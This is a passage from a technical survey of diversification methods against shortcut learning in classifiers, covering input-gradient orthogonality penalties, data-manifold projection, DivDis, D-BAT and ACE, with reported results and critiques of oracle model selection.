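The derivation assumes that an example can change in any direction and still look like real data, but real examples with many input features usually lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of data that lie on a line in a plane. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, even after deployment, the predictors $x_1$ and $x_2$ have orthogonal gradients but always make the same decision.

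Networks can satisfy the orthogonality penalty by exploiting input directions in which the data never vary. Ross and colleagues saw this in 2018 with images in which some pixels never change. The networks can give those pixels enormous gradients without affecting training accuracy. They can also use alternate pixels of the same object, which makes their gradients orthogonal without making the networks rely on different properties of the image.

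Gradients may have a low cosine without a penalty. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) proves that when two-layer networks start from different weights, the parts of their gradients that point away from the data surface are almost uncorrelated. In the tabular experiments, however, random restarts had average squared cosines between 0.8 and 1, so different starting weights alone do not explain a low value there.

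Good accuracy does not rule out the problem either. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) constructs a task on which a classifier makes no test errors, yet its gradient is perpendicular to the data surface for half the examples. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows that two networks can predict the same label at every point yet have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Networks with orthogonal gradients therefore need a further check, such as changing one feature at a time and comparing their predictions.

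Ross and colleagues propose to compare only the parts of the gradients that lie along the surface. If the columns of $J(x)$ are directions along the surface at $x$, the penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\left(J(x)^\top\nabla f(x),\,J(x)^\top\nabla g(x)\right)\right].$$

On a curved two-dimensional surface in three dimensions, the ordinary penalty changed the decision boundaries only slightly, while this version made them differ as much as possible. For most real data the surface is unknown, so one has to estimate it with principal component analysis or an autoencoder. One can also train the ensemble directly on the autoencoder's compressed representation. The maximum number of independent models is then the dimension of the surface or representation. Teney and colleagues found that projecting the gradients failed in early experiments with multilayer networks, because the loss was hard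 to optimise, but worked with linear classifiers.

The data used to estimate the surface matthe as much as the method. If $x_1$ equals $x_2$ throughout the training set, the estimated surface is the line in the direction $(1,1)$. The gradients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same projection onto that line, so their squared cosine is 1 and the penalty treats the two predictors as identical. Separating a shortcut from a core feature that always accompanies it in training therefore requires estimating the surface with some examples where one appears without the other. These examples don't need labels, and Teney and colleagues recommend using the kind of data the model will receive after deployment.

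## Input-gradient penalties on large collections of image models

Ross and colleagues tested a local independence penalty on small datasets and patient records, with at most 13 networks at a time. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues applied a similar penalty to collections of up to 96 image classifiers.

### Many classifiers on one set of features

A network $f$ turns each training image $x_k$ into a list of features $h_k=f(x_k)$, and $n$ small classifiers $g_1,\dots,g_n$ all take this list as their input. Training minimises

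$$\sum_i \mathcal R(g_i\circ f)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla_h g_i^\star(h_k)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^\star(h_k),$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the classification loss over the training set and $g_i^\star$ is the score of the class that classifier $i$ ranks highest. The second term penalises pairs of classifiers whose input gradients point the same way.

A first-order expansion around a training image shows the intended effect:

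$$g_i(h)\approx g_i(h_k)+(h-h_k)\cdot\nabla_h g_i(h_k).$$

All the classifiers fit the label of $x_k$, so the first term is about the same for each. The penalty makes the second term differ, so the predictions diverge as $h$ moves away from the training data.

Ross and colleagues penalised the squared cosine, which is never negative. The dot product can be negative, and for gradients $v_1,\dots,v_n$ at one image,

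$$\sum_{i\ne j}v_i\cdot v_j=\Big\lVert\sum_i v_i\Big\rVert^2-\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is therefore lowest when the gradients are long and point in opposite directions. Two classifiers with gradients $(1,a)$ and $(1,-a)$ have a dot product of $1-a^2$, which falls without limit as $a$ grows, although both still depend on the first input as much as before. If the second input never varies in the data, increasing $a$ does not reduce their accuracy. Teney and colleagues also tried taking the absolute value of each gradient's components, which prevents negative terms from cancelling positive ones. This worked about as well, so cancellation is probably not the main source of their results.

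They first trained the classifiers one after another, as in find-another-explanation, but could not make this work as well as training them together. On the collages, each new model just relied on another pixel of the same digit, even after a very large number of models. Joint training applies the penalty to every pair of classifiers from the start. It needs only modest computation because the classifiers share the feature extractor, which is the computationally heavy part, and all the experiments ran on one laptop.

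### Why difference might bring complexity

Teney and colleagues argue that the penalty leads to complex predictors even though it contains no term for complexity. They use the definition of Shah and colleagues, in which a feature is simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces. If standard training always finds the simplest predictor that fits the data, any diverse set of predictors that also fit it must include more complex ones.

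This holds only if there is a single simplest solution. When several equally simple predictors fit the data, the models in a collection can differ without becoming more complex, as the sequentially trained models did when they relied on different pixels. A more complex feature is also not necessarily the right one. The argument gives a reason to expect some complex predictors in a large enough collection, but experiments are needed to show whether they appear in practice.

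### Four blocks, one block per model

In the four-block collages, every block predicts the label during training, but only one does in each test set. Teney and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the pixels, without a feature extractor. They trained 32 networks at a time and reported the best network's result on each test set, averaged over five runs.

| Best model on each test set (Teney and colleagues, 2021) | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
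|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound: only this block predictive in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit. With the penalty, every run produced models that used each of the other blocks. With 32 models, the best scores covered 80% of the gap between chance and the upper bound on house numbers, 70% on clothing and 59% on objects. The logit penalty had left scores on all three blocks at chance.

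However, no single model learned all four blocks. In a more detailed breakdown, the best model on house numbers scored 79.3% on them and 51.0% on the digits. It still relied on only one block, so it would fail if the house numbers turned out to be the shortcut. The method produces a collection that contains a suitable model, but most of the models are unsuitable for any given test set. Even with the penalty, more models used the digits and clothing than the other two blocks.

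### Photographs and the choice of the best model

For Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on the frozen features of a pretrained ResNet-50. For PACS, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on three of the four visual styles and froze it. They then trained 64 classifiers on its features and tested them on the remaining style. For both datasets, they multiplied each gradient by the features before taking the dot product, which worked clearly better than using the plain gradient.

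| Accuracy (Teney and colleagues, 2021) | Average or random model | Ensemble of all 64 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, no penalty | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR, gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, no penalty | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

The PACS figures are averages over the four test styles. Choosing the best model raised the score by 1.3 points with the penalty and by 0.9 points without it, so part of the 84.2% comes from using the test labels to choose among 64 candidates.

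On BAR, the best model gained 2.2 points, or about 14 of the 654 test images. Penalising the size of the logits or the length of each gradient gave a best model with practically the same accuracy, 67.0%. The gradient penalty had a slightly larger advantage in the ensemble, where the logit penalty reached 65.2%.

Teney and colleagues were surprised that the average model also improved, since a wider spread could just as well have produced more bad models than good ones. Their explanation is that the collection can only spread towards complexity, and that complex features are the useful ones on BAR. They do not expect this on every dataset.

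The best-model figures use oracle selection, which picks the model with the highest test accuracy. The researchers also used test accuracy to set the strength of every penalty on BAR, because they found no other reliable way, and to decide when to stop fine-tuning the ResNet on PACS. The ensemble's 66.1% on BAR therefore depends on test labels too, even though it doesn't require choosing among the members.

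Teney and colleagues defend oracle selection by arguing that identically distributed training data cannot show which feature will keep working in a new setting. Choosing the right feature therefore requires outside information, which their method uses only after training. This could be a small labelled sample from the new setting or an expert's inspection of the models. The best model's score is then the upper limit for any selection strategy. They add that rival methods were also implicitly selected on test scores, because methods that did not improve those scores rarely got published.

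The first point justifies reporting the figure as an upper bound, but not comparing it with the score of a usable procedure, because the figure doesn't show how close a real selection strategy can come to it. The second point is a fair criticism of other results on PACS, but it doesn't make this result any easier to obtain.

A check on a second dataset, VLCS, is more persuasive. The researchers used the models that had scored best on PACS paintings to detect horses and people in VLCS images, without further training. The average AUC was 0.797 for models trained with the gradient penalty and 0.746 for those trained without it. Models trained with other penalties scored between 0.735 and 0.763. The chosen models had therefore done more than fit the quirks of the PACS test images. But the check covers only two classes in one new dataset, and choosing the models still required labelled paintings.

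### Restricting gradients to the directions in which data vary

The 2021 method needed many models because the penalty has trivial solutions. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney and colleagues found that networks trained with only the squared-cosine penalty each relied on one or a few pixels.

Their remedy is a second penalty, which discourages sensitivity to changes that real images do not show:

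$$\mathcal L_{\text{manifold}}=\left\lVert \mathrm{proj}(x,\nabla_x f(x))-\nabla_x f(x)\right\rVert^2.$$

The function $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the surface on which the data lie. With principal component analysis, it keeps the components along the directions in which the images vary most. A variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it, can follow a curved surface. To project a gradient, the method passes it through the autoencoder's layers with the constant terms removed and the same units active as for the image $x$.

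The full loss adds this term to the classification loss and the squared cosine. It allows some deviation from the surface, unlike the exact projection that had failed in multilayer networks.

An optional last step improves accuracy. It assigns each pixel of each image to the model with the largest gradient there. It then trains each model further, without either penalty, on images that keep that model's pixels and fill the rest with values from other images. One can also train a new model on the combined pixels of several chosen models.

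| Best model on each test set (Teney and colleagues, 2022) | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound: networks trained on images like those in the test set | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |
| Dot product, 8 models | 99.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 50.5% |
| Dot product, 128 models | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Squared cosine, 1,024 models | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
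| Squared cosine and surface penalty, 8 models | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same 8 models after further training | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |

As few as four models together learned something from every block. Accuracy fell with more than 24 models, which fits the limit set by the dimension of the data surface, estimated at about 24. Although the networks were fully connected and had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, their gradients now covered whole regions of the image.

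These are again oracle figures. Mucsányi and colleagues call them upper bounds because the model was chosen using the entire test set, while a practitioner would have at most a few labelled examples. With eight models, the older dot-product penalty averaged 73.7% over the four test sets in the 2021 paper but only 64.2% in the 2022 experiments, possibly because the latter used smaller networks and images that were shrunk and smoothed differently. The surface penalty clearly helped on these images, but the size of its advantage may not carry over to others.

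The method derived the surface from the training and test images together. It used no test labels, but it needs examples in which the four blocks vary independently, and the test images supplied them.

### Tumour images and questions about photographs

Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with images from several hospitals, is a more realistic test. Teney and colleagues froze a network that others had trained on Camelyon17 and fitted 12 linear classifiers to its features. The exact projection was workable here because the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, which is the same for every image.

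The best classifier scored 68.4% on the test hospital after standard training, 74.6% with the squared cosine, and 81.6% with both the squared cosine and the projection. The additional training steps raised this to 82.5%. The network never changed, so its features must already have contained the information that the standard classifier did not use.

The results depended heavily on the starting network. Across ten networks that differed only in their random seed, the full method raised the best score by 0.9 to 15.1 points, and the final scores ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%. Training the shared network along with the classifiers would not remove this dependence, because the network could copy the same feature into several channels. Each classifier could then use its own copy, and the gradients would be orthogonal even though the classifiers recognised the same feature. The method can therefore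 recover features that a frozen network already computes, but it cannot make the network learn new ones.

The classifier that did best on the validation images was typically not the best on the test images, which came from a different hospital. Neither hospital supplied training data. But a small sample of test images was enough to choose a classifier for that hospital, because accuracy on 1% of them (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

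Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) also used the 2021 penalty to study how accuracy on familiar data relates to accuracy on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they trained sets of 24 linear classifiers on Camelyon17 features. Ordinary classifiers all had nearly the same accuracy on the training hospitals, while the penalty produced a much wider range. As accuracy on the training hospitals increased, accuracy on the new hospital rose and then fell, so choosing the classifier that did best on the training hospitals would have missed the ones that did best on the new one. Teney and colleagues chose the number of models and the penalty strength to obtain a wide range, so the experiment shows that such classifiers exist but not how common they are.

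Results on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, were mixed. For yes/no questions, Teney and colleagues trained three models and measured the best one's accuracy on a subset with uncommon answers. Using both penalties raised this accuracy from 66.5% to 72.5%. When they used all the questions, the corresponding accuracy was 35.6% without the penalties and at most 35.2% with them.

### Orthogonal gradients are not separate features

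*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* objects that two classifiers can use separate features without having orthogonal gradients. Restricting gradients to the data surface does not resolve this. Suppose the causes $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent given the label, and the recorded inputs are $x_1=z_1$ and $x_2=z_1+z_2$. A classifier that uses only $z_1$ has the gradient $(1,0)$, and one that uses only $z_2$ has the gradient $(-1,1)$. Their squared cosine is 0.5, as in the earlier example of mixed inputs. Projection leaves these gradients unchanged because the data vary in every direction of the plane.

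The dot product, in contrast, is $-1$, so the 2021 penalty favours this pair. If the second input were $z_2-z_1$ instead, the classifier on $z_2$ would have the gradient $(1,1)$, the dot product would be $+1$, and the same penalty would discourage the pair. The penalty's effect thus depends on the sign with which the inputs mix the causes. The channels of a pretrained network probably mix many properties of an image with arbitrary signs.

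The paper proposes to define separateness by the causes themselves. Two variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ are orthogonal in its sense if they are independent given the label and together determine the input, through a smooth mapping that one can invert. It then constructs a classifier for $z_2$ from two others. The principal classifier $w_1$ gives the probability of each class from $z_1$ alone, and the full classifier $w_x$ gives it from the whole input. Because the causes are independent given the label, their contributions to the odds multiply, so dividing by the contribution of $z_1$ leaves that of $z_2$:

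$$w_2(x)_i=\frac{P(Y=i)\,w_x(x)_i/w_1(x)_i}{\sum_j P(Y=j)\,w_x(x)_j/w_1(x)_j}.$$

For two equally common classes, this amounts to subtracting the log-odds of the principal classifier from those of the full one. In the example above, let each cause average $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The full classifier's log-odds are $2z_1+2z_2=2x_2$, and the principal classifier's are $2z_1=2x_1$. The difference is $2(x_2-x_1)=2z_2$, which is the correct log-odds given $z_2$ alone, and we can calculate it without knowing how the inputs mix the causes.

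The method works most directly when someone already knows which attribute to remove. In one experiment, the aim was to predict income from census data without relying on gender. The principal classifier was the frequency of each income class among men and among women, and the correction required no retraining. It reduced a measure of the difference in error rates between men and women from 0.20 to 0.12, but also reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 81.6%. An existing method that trains a network against the attribute did better on both measures, at 0.07 and 84.0%.

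When the shortcut is unknown, the full classifier is hard to obtain. If standard training on the collages yields a network that uses only the digit, the full and principal classifiers are the same, and dividing one's predictions by the other's leaves even odds for every image. The division also requires that the principal classifier never assign any label a probability of 1, which rules out a shortcut that determines the label perfectly. The paper acknowledges that simplicity bias can spoil the full classifier, and suggests training it with the gradient penalties of Ross and colleagues and Teney and colleagues.

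## Training predictors to disagree on unlabelled data

Two networks can have orthogonal input gradients and still give the same answer for every image they are given after training. In 2022 two research groups proposed comparing the networks' answers directly, on unlabelled images where the competing features point to different labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the idea with training photographs that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. A classifier can fit these photographs equally well using the animal or the background, a situation known as underspecification. Given a photograph of a cow on sand, however, a classifier that uses the animal answers "cow" and one that uses the background answers "camel". Training several predictors to fit the labels and also to disagree on such photographs should therefore produce one predictor of each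 kind.

Researchers call the candidate predictors hypotheses. Diversification methods reward several hypotheses for differing from one another. The two from 2022, DivDis and D-BAT, both need unlabelled images in which the features do not always occur together, but they define disagreement differently.

### DivDis: heads with independent answers

DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, or heads, that share all the earlier layers. Each head $f_i$ learns the labelled training data in the usual way. On the unlabelled target data, training also reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads:

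$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\Vert\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\right).$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of head $i$ for a random target image, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss is zero when the predictions are statistically independent.

Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, because a head that reverses the first head's answer for every target image disagrees with it completely but uses the same feature. The mutual information between two such heads is as high as if they always agreed, because each head's answer determines the other's.

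A head can also reach zero mutual information by giving the same answer for every target image. A second term discourages this by comparing the head's overall class proportions with a distribution $p(y)$ that the user expects in the target data:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\hat y_i)\,\Vert\,p(y)\right).$$

With two equally common classes, a head that always gives the same answer has a penalty of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, and one that divides its answers evenly has none. The full objective is

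$$\sum_i\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xent}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the classification loss on the labelled data. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard one, because the network processes a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

DivDis computes the two extra terms from the heads' probabilities, averaged over a batch. A head can therefore satisfy both terms by giving each class a probability of one half on every target image, because it then has no mutual information with any other head and its class proportions look balanced. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) that DivDis has no term that rewards confident predictions. They found it relatively weak at recovering both features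 on realistic datasets.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

After training, someone still has to identify the head that uses the intended feature. DivDis ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, $\sum_{i\neq j}|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|$, and a person labels the top $m$ images. DivDis then keeps the head with the highest accuracy on these images. Labelling images on which all heads agree wouldn't help choose between them.

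Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. On the stacked images of MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to choose between the heads if it was for an image on which they disagreed, whereas labelling random images took about 32. Lee and colleagues also showed that a person may not need target labels to choose. A map of the image regions that influenced each head showed that one head used the digit and the other the photograph. A person can choose from these maps only if they already know which region should matter.

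For randomly chosen labels, the paper derives a number that guarantees a good choice. If the error rates of the best and second-best of $N$ heads differ by $\Delta$, then

$$m=\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels are enough to pick the best head with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For two heads and 95% certainty, this gives 141 labels if the error rates are 25 points apart and 36 if they are 50 points apart. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer labels will often do.

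### D-BAT: a second network that contradicts the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. Their method, D-BAT, starts with a network $h_1$ trained in the standard way. It then trains $h_2$ to fit the same labels while contradicting $h_1$ on the unlabelled images $\tilde x$:

$$\min_{h_2}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal L(h_2(x),y)+\alpha\sum_{\tilde x}\mathcal A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2).$$

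For two classes, the second term is

$$\mathcal A_{\tilde x}(h_1,h_2)=-\log\left(p^{(0)}_{h_1}p^{(1)}_{h_2}+p^{(1)}_{h_1}p^{(0)}_{h_2}\right),$$

where $p^{(c)}_{h}$ is the probability that network $h$ gives to class $c$ for the image $\tilde x$. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks differ if one draws an answer at random from each prediction. The loss is close to zero when both networks are confident and contradict each other, and large when both are confident of the same class. With more than two classes, D-BAT takes the class that one network predicts and groups all the others together as a single alternative.

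The method rests on a worst-case argument. If some predictor is right on both the training data and the new data, it is among the predictors that fit the training data. The error of $h_1$ on the new data therefore can't exceed its largest disagreement there with any predictor in that set. D-BAT tries to find the predictor that disagrees most. Training both networks at once was less stable than training them one after the other, and it tended to give two moderately complex predictors and lose the simplest one. Pagliardini and colleagues wanted to keep the simplest predictor because the simplest feature may be the right one.

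They prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a small example. Two binary features, $c$ and $s$, both equal the label in every training example, and the first predictor uses only $c$. The unlabelled data contain the two combinations that never occur in training, $(c,s)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, equally often. The disagreement term is then

$$\tfrac12\left[-\log P_2(0\mid 1,0)-\log P_2(1\mid 0,1)\right],$$

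where $P_2(y\mid c,s)$ is the probability that the second predictor gives to label $y$. This is lowest when the second predictor answers 0 for $(1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,1)$. The training labels already fix its answers for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so its answer equals $s$ in all four cases. The condition is that the unlabelled data contain the features in new combinations, which Pagliardini and colleagues call counterfactual correlations.

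### How often colour and shape should agree

The two losses favour different unlabelled data. Take images with two colours and two shapes, all equally common, and two predictors, one that uses colour and one that uses shape. Let $r$ be the fraction of unlabelled images on which they give the same answer. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, call this the spurious ratio. Each of the two ways to agree then has probability $r/2$, and each of the two ways to differ has probability $(1-r)/2$. If the answers were independent, all four probabilities would be $1/4$, so the mutual information in bits is

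$$I(r)=r\log_2(2r)+(1-r)\log_2\left(2(1-r)\right).$$

The two predictors disagree on a fraction $1-r$ of the images. The last column of the table gives D-BAT's loss when each predictor assigns a probability of 0.99 to its answer.

| Fraction $r$ on which colour and shape agree | Mutual information (bits) | Disagreement | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 75% | 1.00 |
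| 0.5 | 0.00 | 50% | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 25% | 2.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 3.92 |

Mutual information is lowest at $r=0.5$, where colour gives no information about shape. Disagreement is greatest at $r=0$, where every image has the colour of one class and the shape of the other.

At $r=0$, the DivDis loss penalises a colour predictor and a shape predictor as much as two copies of the same predictor, because each one's output determines the other's. It therefore favours a different pair, such as one predictor that uses colour and another that uses a blend of colour and shape. At $r=0.5$, half of the unlabelled images look like training images, and on these D-BAT's disagreement term pushes the second network away from the answer that the training labels support. At $r=1$, neither method can separate the features.

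The two papers disagree because they use different values of this fraction. Both illustrate their methods with points in a square, where the labelled points fill two opposite quadrants. Lee and colleagues spread the unlabelled points over all four quadrants ($r=0.5$), and DivDis separates the two features. Pagliardini and colleagues placed them only in the two quadrants without labelled points ($r=0$). There, minimising mutual information gave a diagonal boundary that mixes the features, and they concluded that mutual information is theoretically the wrong measure. That conclusion holds for their choice of points but not in general. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors, D-BAT recovers the intended predictor at $r=0$ and a sequential version of DivDis does so at $r=0.5$.

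Daniels and colleagues designed ACE to depend less on the exact fraction. The user supplies a lower bound on how often the features disagree in the unlabelled data. With two heads, ACE selects the images that come closest to being labelled 0 by the first head and 1 by the second, and trains both heads to make those predictions more confidently. It does the same with the labels reversed, and ignores the rest. In the example above, the colour and shape predictors reach the lowest possible loss whenever the bound is no higher than $1-r$. A cautious guess is therefore enough in principle, although ACE uses less of the available evidence when the bound is far below the true rate.

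### Results when the shortcut is perfect

In several datasets, Lee and colleagues removed every training image or sentence that contradicted the shortcut, so methods such as group DRO had no exceptions to reweight. The unlabelled target data still contained every combination of label and shortcut.

| Worst-group accuracy (Lee and colleagues) | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
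| Waterbirds (shortcut: background) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (shortcut: lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, wavy hair (shortcut: high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| MultiNLI sentence pairs (shortcut: negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did much better on three of these tasks and worse on wavy hair. On Waterbirds, two independently trained networks with the same selection step reached only 36.0%, so using labels to choose between two predictors does not by itself explain DivDis's advantage. The term for class proportions also helped on Waterbirds, where DivDis reached 77.5% without it.

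On Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 target labels beat two alternatives that used 128. One alternative added the labelled images to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on them. Neither used the unlabelled images, so the comparison shows that DivDis needs fewer labels, but not that it needs less data overall.

The same caution applies to Lee and colleagues' comparison of DivDis with the 2021 gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues on four-block collages. DivDis with four heads reached 75.1% accuracy on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on objects, while 16 separate networks with the gradient penalty reached 72.1%, 64.6% and 58.4%. DivDis also trained on unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently, and the gradient penalty did not use these. On collages with twice the height and width, DivDis scored about the same, but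 Lee and colleagues' reimplementation of the gradient penalty fell to about chance on every block except the digit.

On the original Waterbirds dataset, which includes some exceptions to the correlation between bird and background, DivDis did no better than the best reweighting method when both were tuned on worst-group accuracy (85.6% against 86.7%). When both were tuned on average accuracy instead, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.0%, while the reweighting method fell to 62.5%. Lee and colleagues also found that settings with high accuracy on held-out training data tended to have high worst-group accuracy, so users may be able to tune DivDis without group labels. On CelebA hair colour, DivDis was equally insensitive to the tuning metric, but its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the reweighting method tuned on the worst group.

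Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a shortcut that occurs naturally in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, and a standard network partly relies on the drain to detect the condition. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The gain is small, and they had selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

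Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled images from the test distribution and with images that were clearly different. In one task, for example, the training and test images paired a digit with a car or truck, while the different images paired digits with frogs, cats and other objects.

| Test accuracy (Pagliardini and colleagues) | Standard training | D-BAT, test-like images | D-BAT, other images |
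|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds (all images) | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |
| Camelyon17 tumours | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

D-BAT was trained on digits whose colour and shape both identified the class, and it raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%. On Office-Home, a set of images of household objects in several visual styles, accuracy barely changed (50.4% against 51.1%).

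These figures are for whichever of the two networks had the higher validation accuracy. In the digit experiments, the shortcut was also random in the validation images, so the network was chosen using labelled data from the shifted distribution, much as DivDis does with its 16 labels. The Waterbirds scores cover all groups together, so they are not comparable with the worst-group scores for DivDis.

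DivDis and D-BAT are most comparable on Camelyon17, where both can use unlabelled images from the validation hospital and are tested on images from a different hospital. DivDis scored 90.4% and D-BAT 88.8%, though the experiments differed in other ways. The best of the other methods that Lee and colleagues listed, all of which also used unlabelled images, scored 86.7%.

### Telling the two datasets apart

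Pagliardini and colleagues warn that poorly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. Suppose the unlabelled images come from a different camera than the training images. The second network can learn to recognise the camera, then copy the first network's answers on training images and reverse them on unlabelled ones. It then fits every training label and contradicts the first network on every unlabelled image, so both terms of the loss are as low as they can be, but it still relies on the first network's feature. Pagliardini and colleagues expect this whenever distinguishing the two datasets is easier than learning another feature.

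The strategy is harmless if the datasets differ only in how the features combine. With two colours and two shapes, a network that follows colour when the features match, and the opposite of colour when they conflict, always gives the same answer as one that follows shape. D-BAT's theorem covers only this case, because $c$ and $s$ are the only inputs. Real images from a new source usually also differ in lighting, resolution or content.

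This may be one reason why D-BAT's accuracy on cars and trucks dropped from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed other objects. A network could recognise that an image contained neither a car nor a truck and reverse its answer. But the result does not prove that this happened, because the unlabelled images also did not train the network to distinguish the two vehicles, which could explain the drop too. DivDis could in principle have the same problem. A head could use the shortcut on familiar images and some irrelevant property, such as brightness, on the target images, which would make its answers there independent of the other head's.

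Pagliardini and colleagues found that large networks needed a smaller disagreement weight $\alpha$, which they attribute partly to these networks being able to find such shortcuts more easily. Across their experiments, $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to $10^{-6}$.

The lowest weight, $\alpha=10^{-6}$, was used for Camelyon17, which makes the large gain there hard to interpret. The slope of the disagreement loss with respect to the second network's logit is never more than 1, so after weighting it is at most one millionth. The slope of the usual loss on a labelled example falls to that level only when the margin reaches about 14, where the network is almost completely certain. Disagreement this weak could still matter late in training, but the network might also have adapted to the new hospital just by processing its images, for instance through layers that normalise activity over each batch. Repeating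 the training with the same images and $\alpha=0$ would distinguish these explanations.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can be useful even without choosing between the predictors. When two confident networks contradict each other, their average prediction is uncertain, which can indicate that an input is unlike the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most of D-BAT's probabilities were below 0.7. On the five training classes, D-BAT's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensembles.

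A network that distinguishes the two datasets is much less of a problem for this purpose, because changing its answer on unfamiliar images produces the warning whatever the reason for the change. However, the disagreement must extend to kinds of images that were not in the unlabelled set.

Training whole networks to disagree on supplied outside images is computationally expensive, as Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, note. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, avoid both the extra images and much of the computation. They work with satellite photographs and spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses and can run on low-power hardware. They freeze each trained network and attach five small heads, which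 learn the correct labels on clean images and learn to differ on blurred copies of the training images. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}-0.3\,D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the classification loss on clean images and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the average divergence of each head's prediction from the mean prediction on blurred ones.

Three frozen copies of a transformer-based network, each with five heads, separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs with an area under the ROC curve of 97.1%. The same heads without the disagreement term reached 95.1%, and five complete networks reached 94.8%. With a convolutional network, the results were closer together, at 92.1% for the heads with the disagreement term, 91.3% for the heads without it, and 91.8% for five complete networks. On some other datasets, the five complete networks missed fewer unfamiliar images when the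 threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

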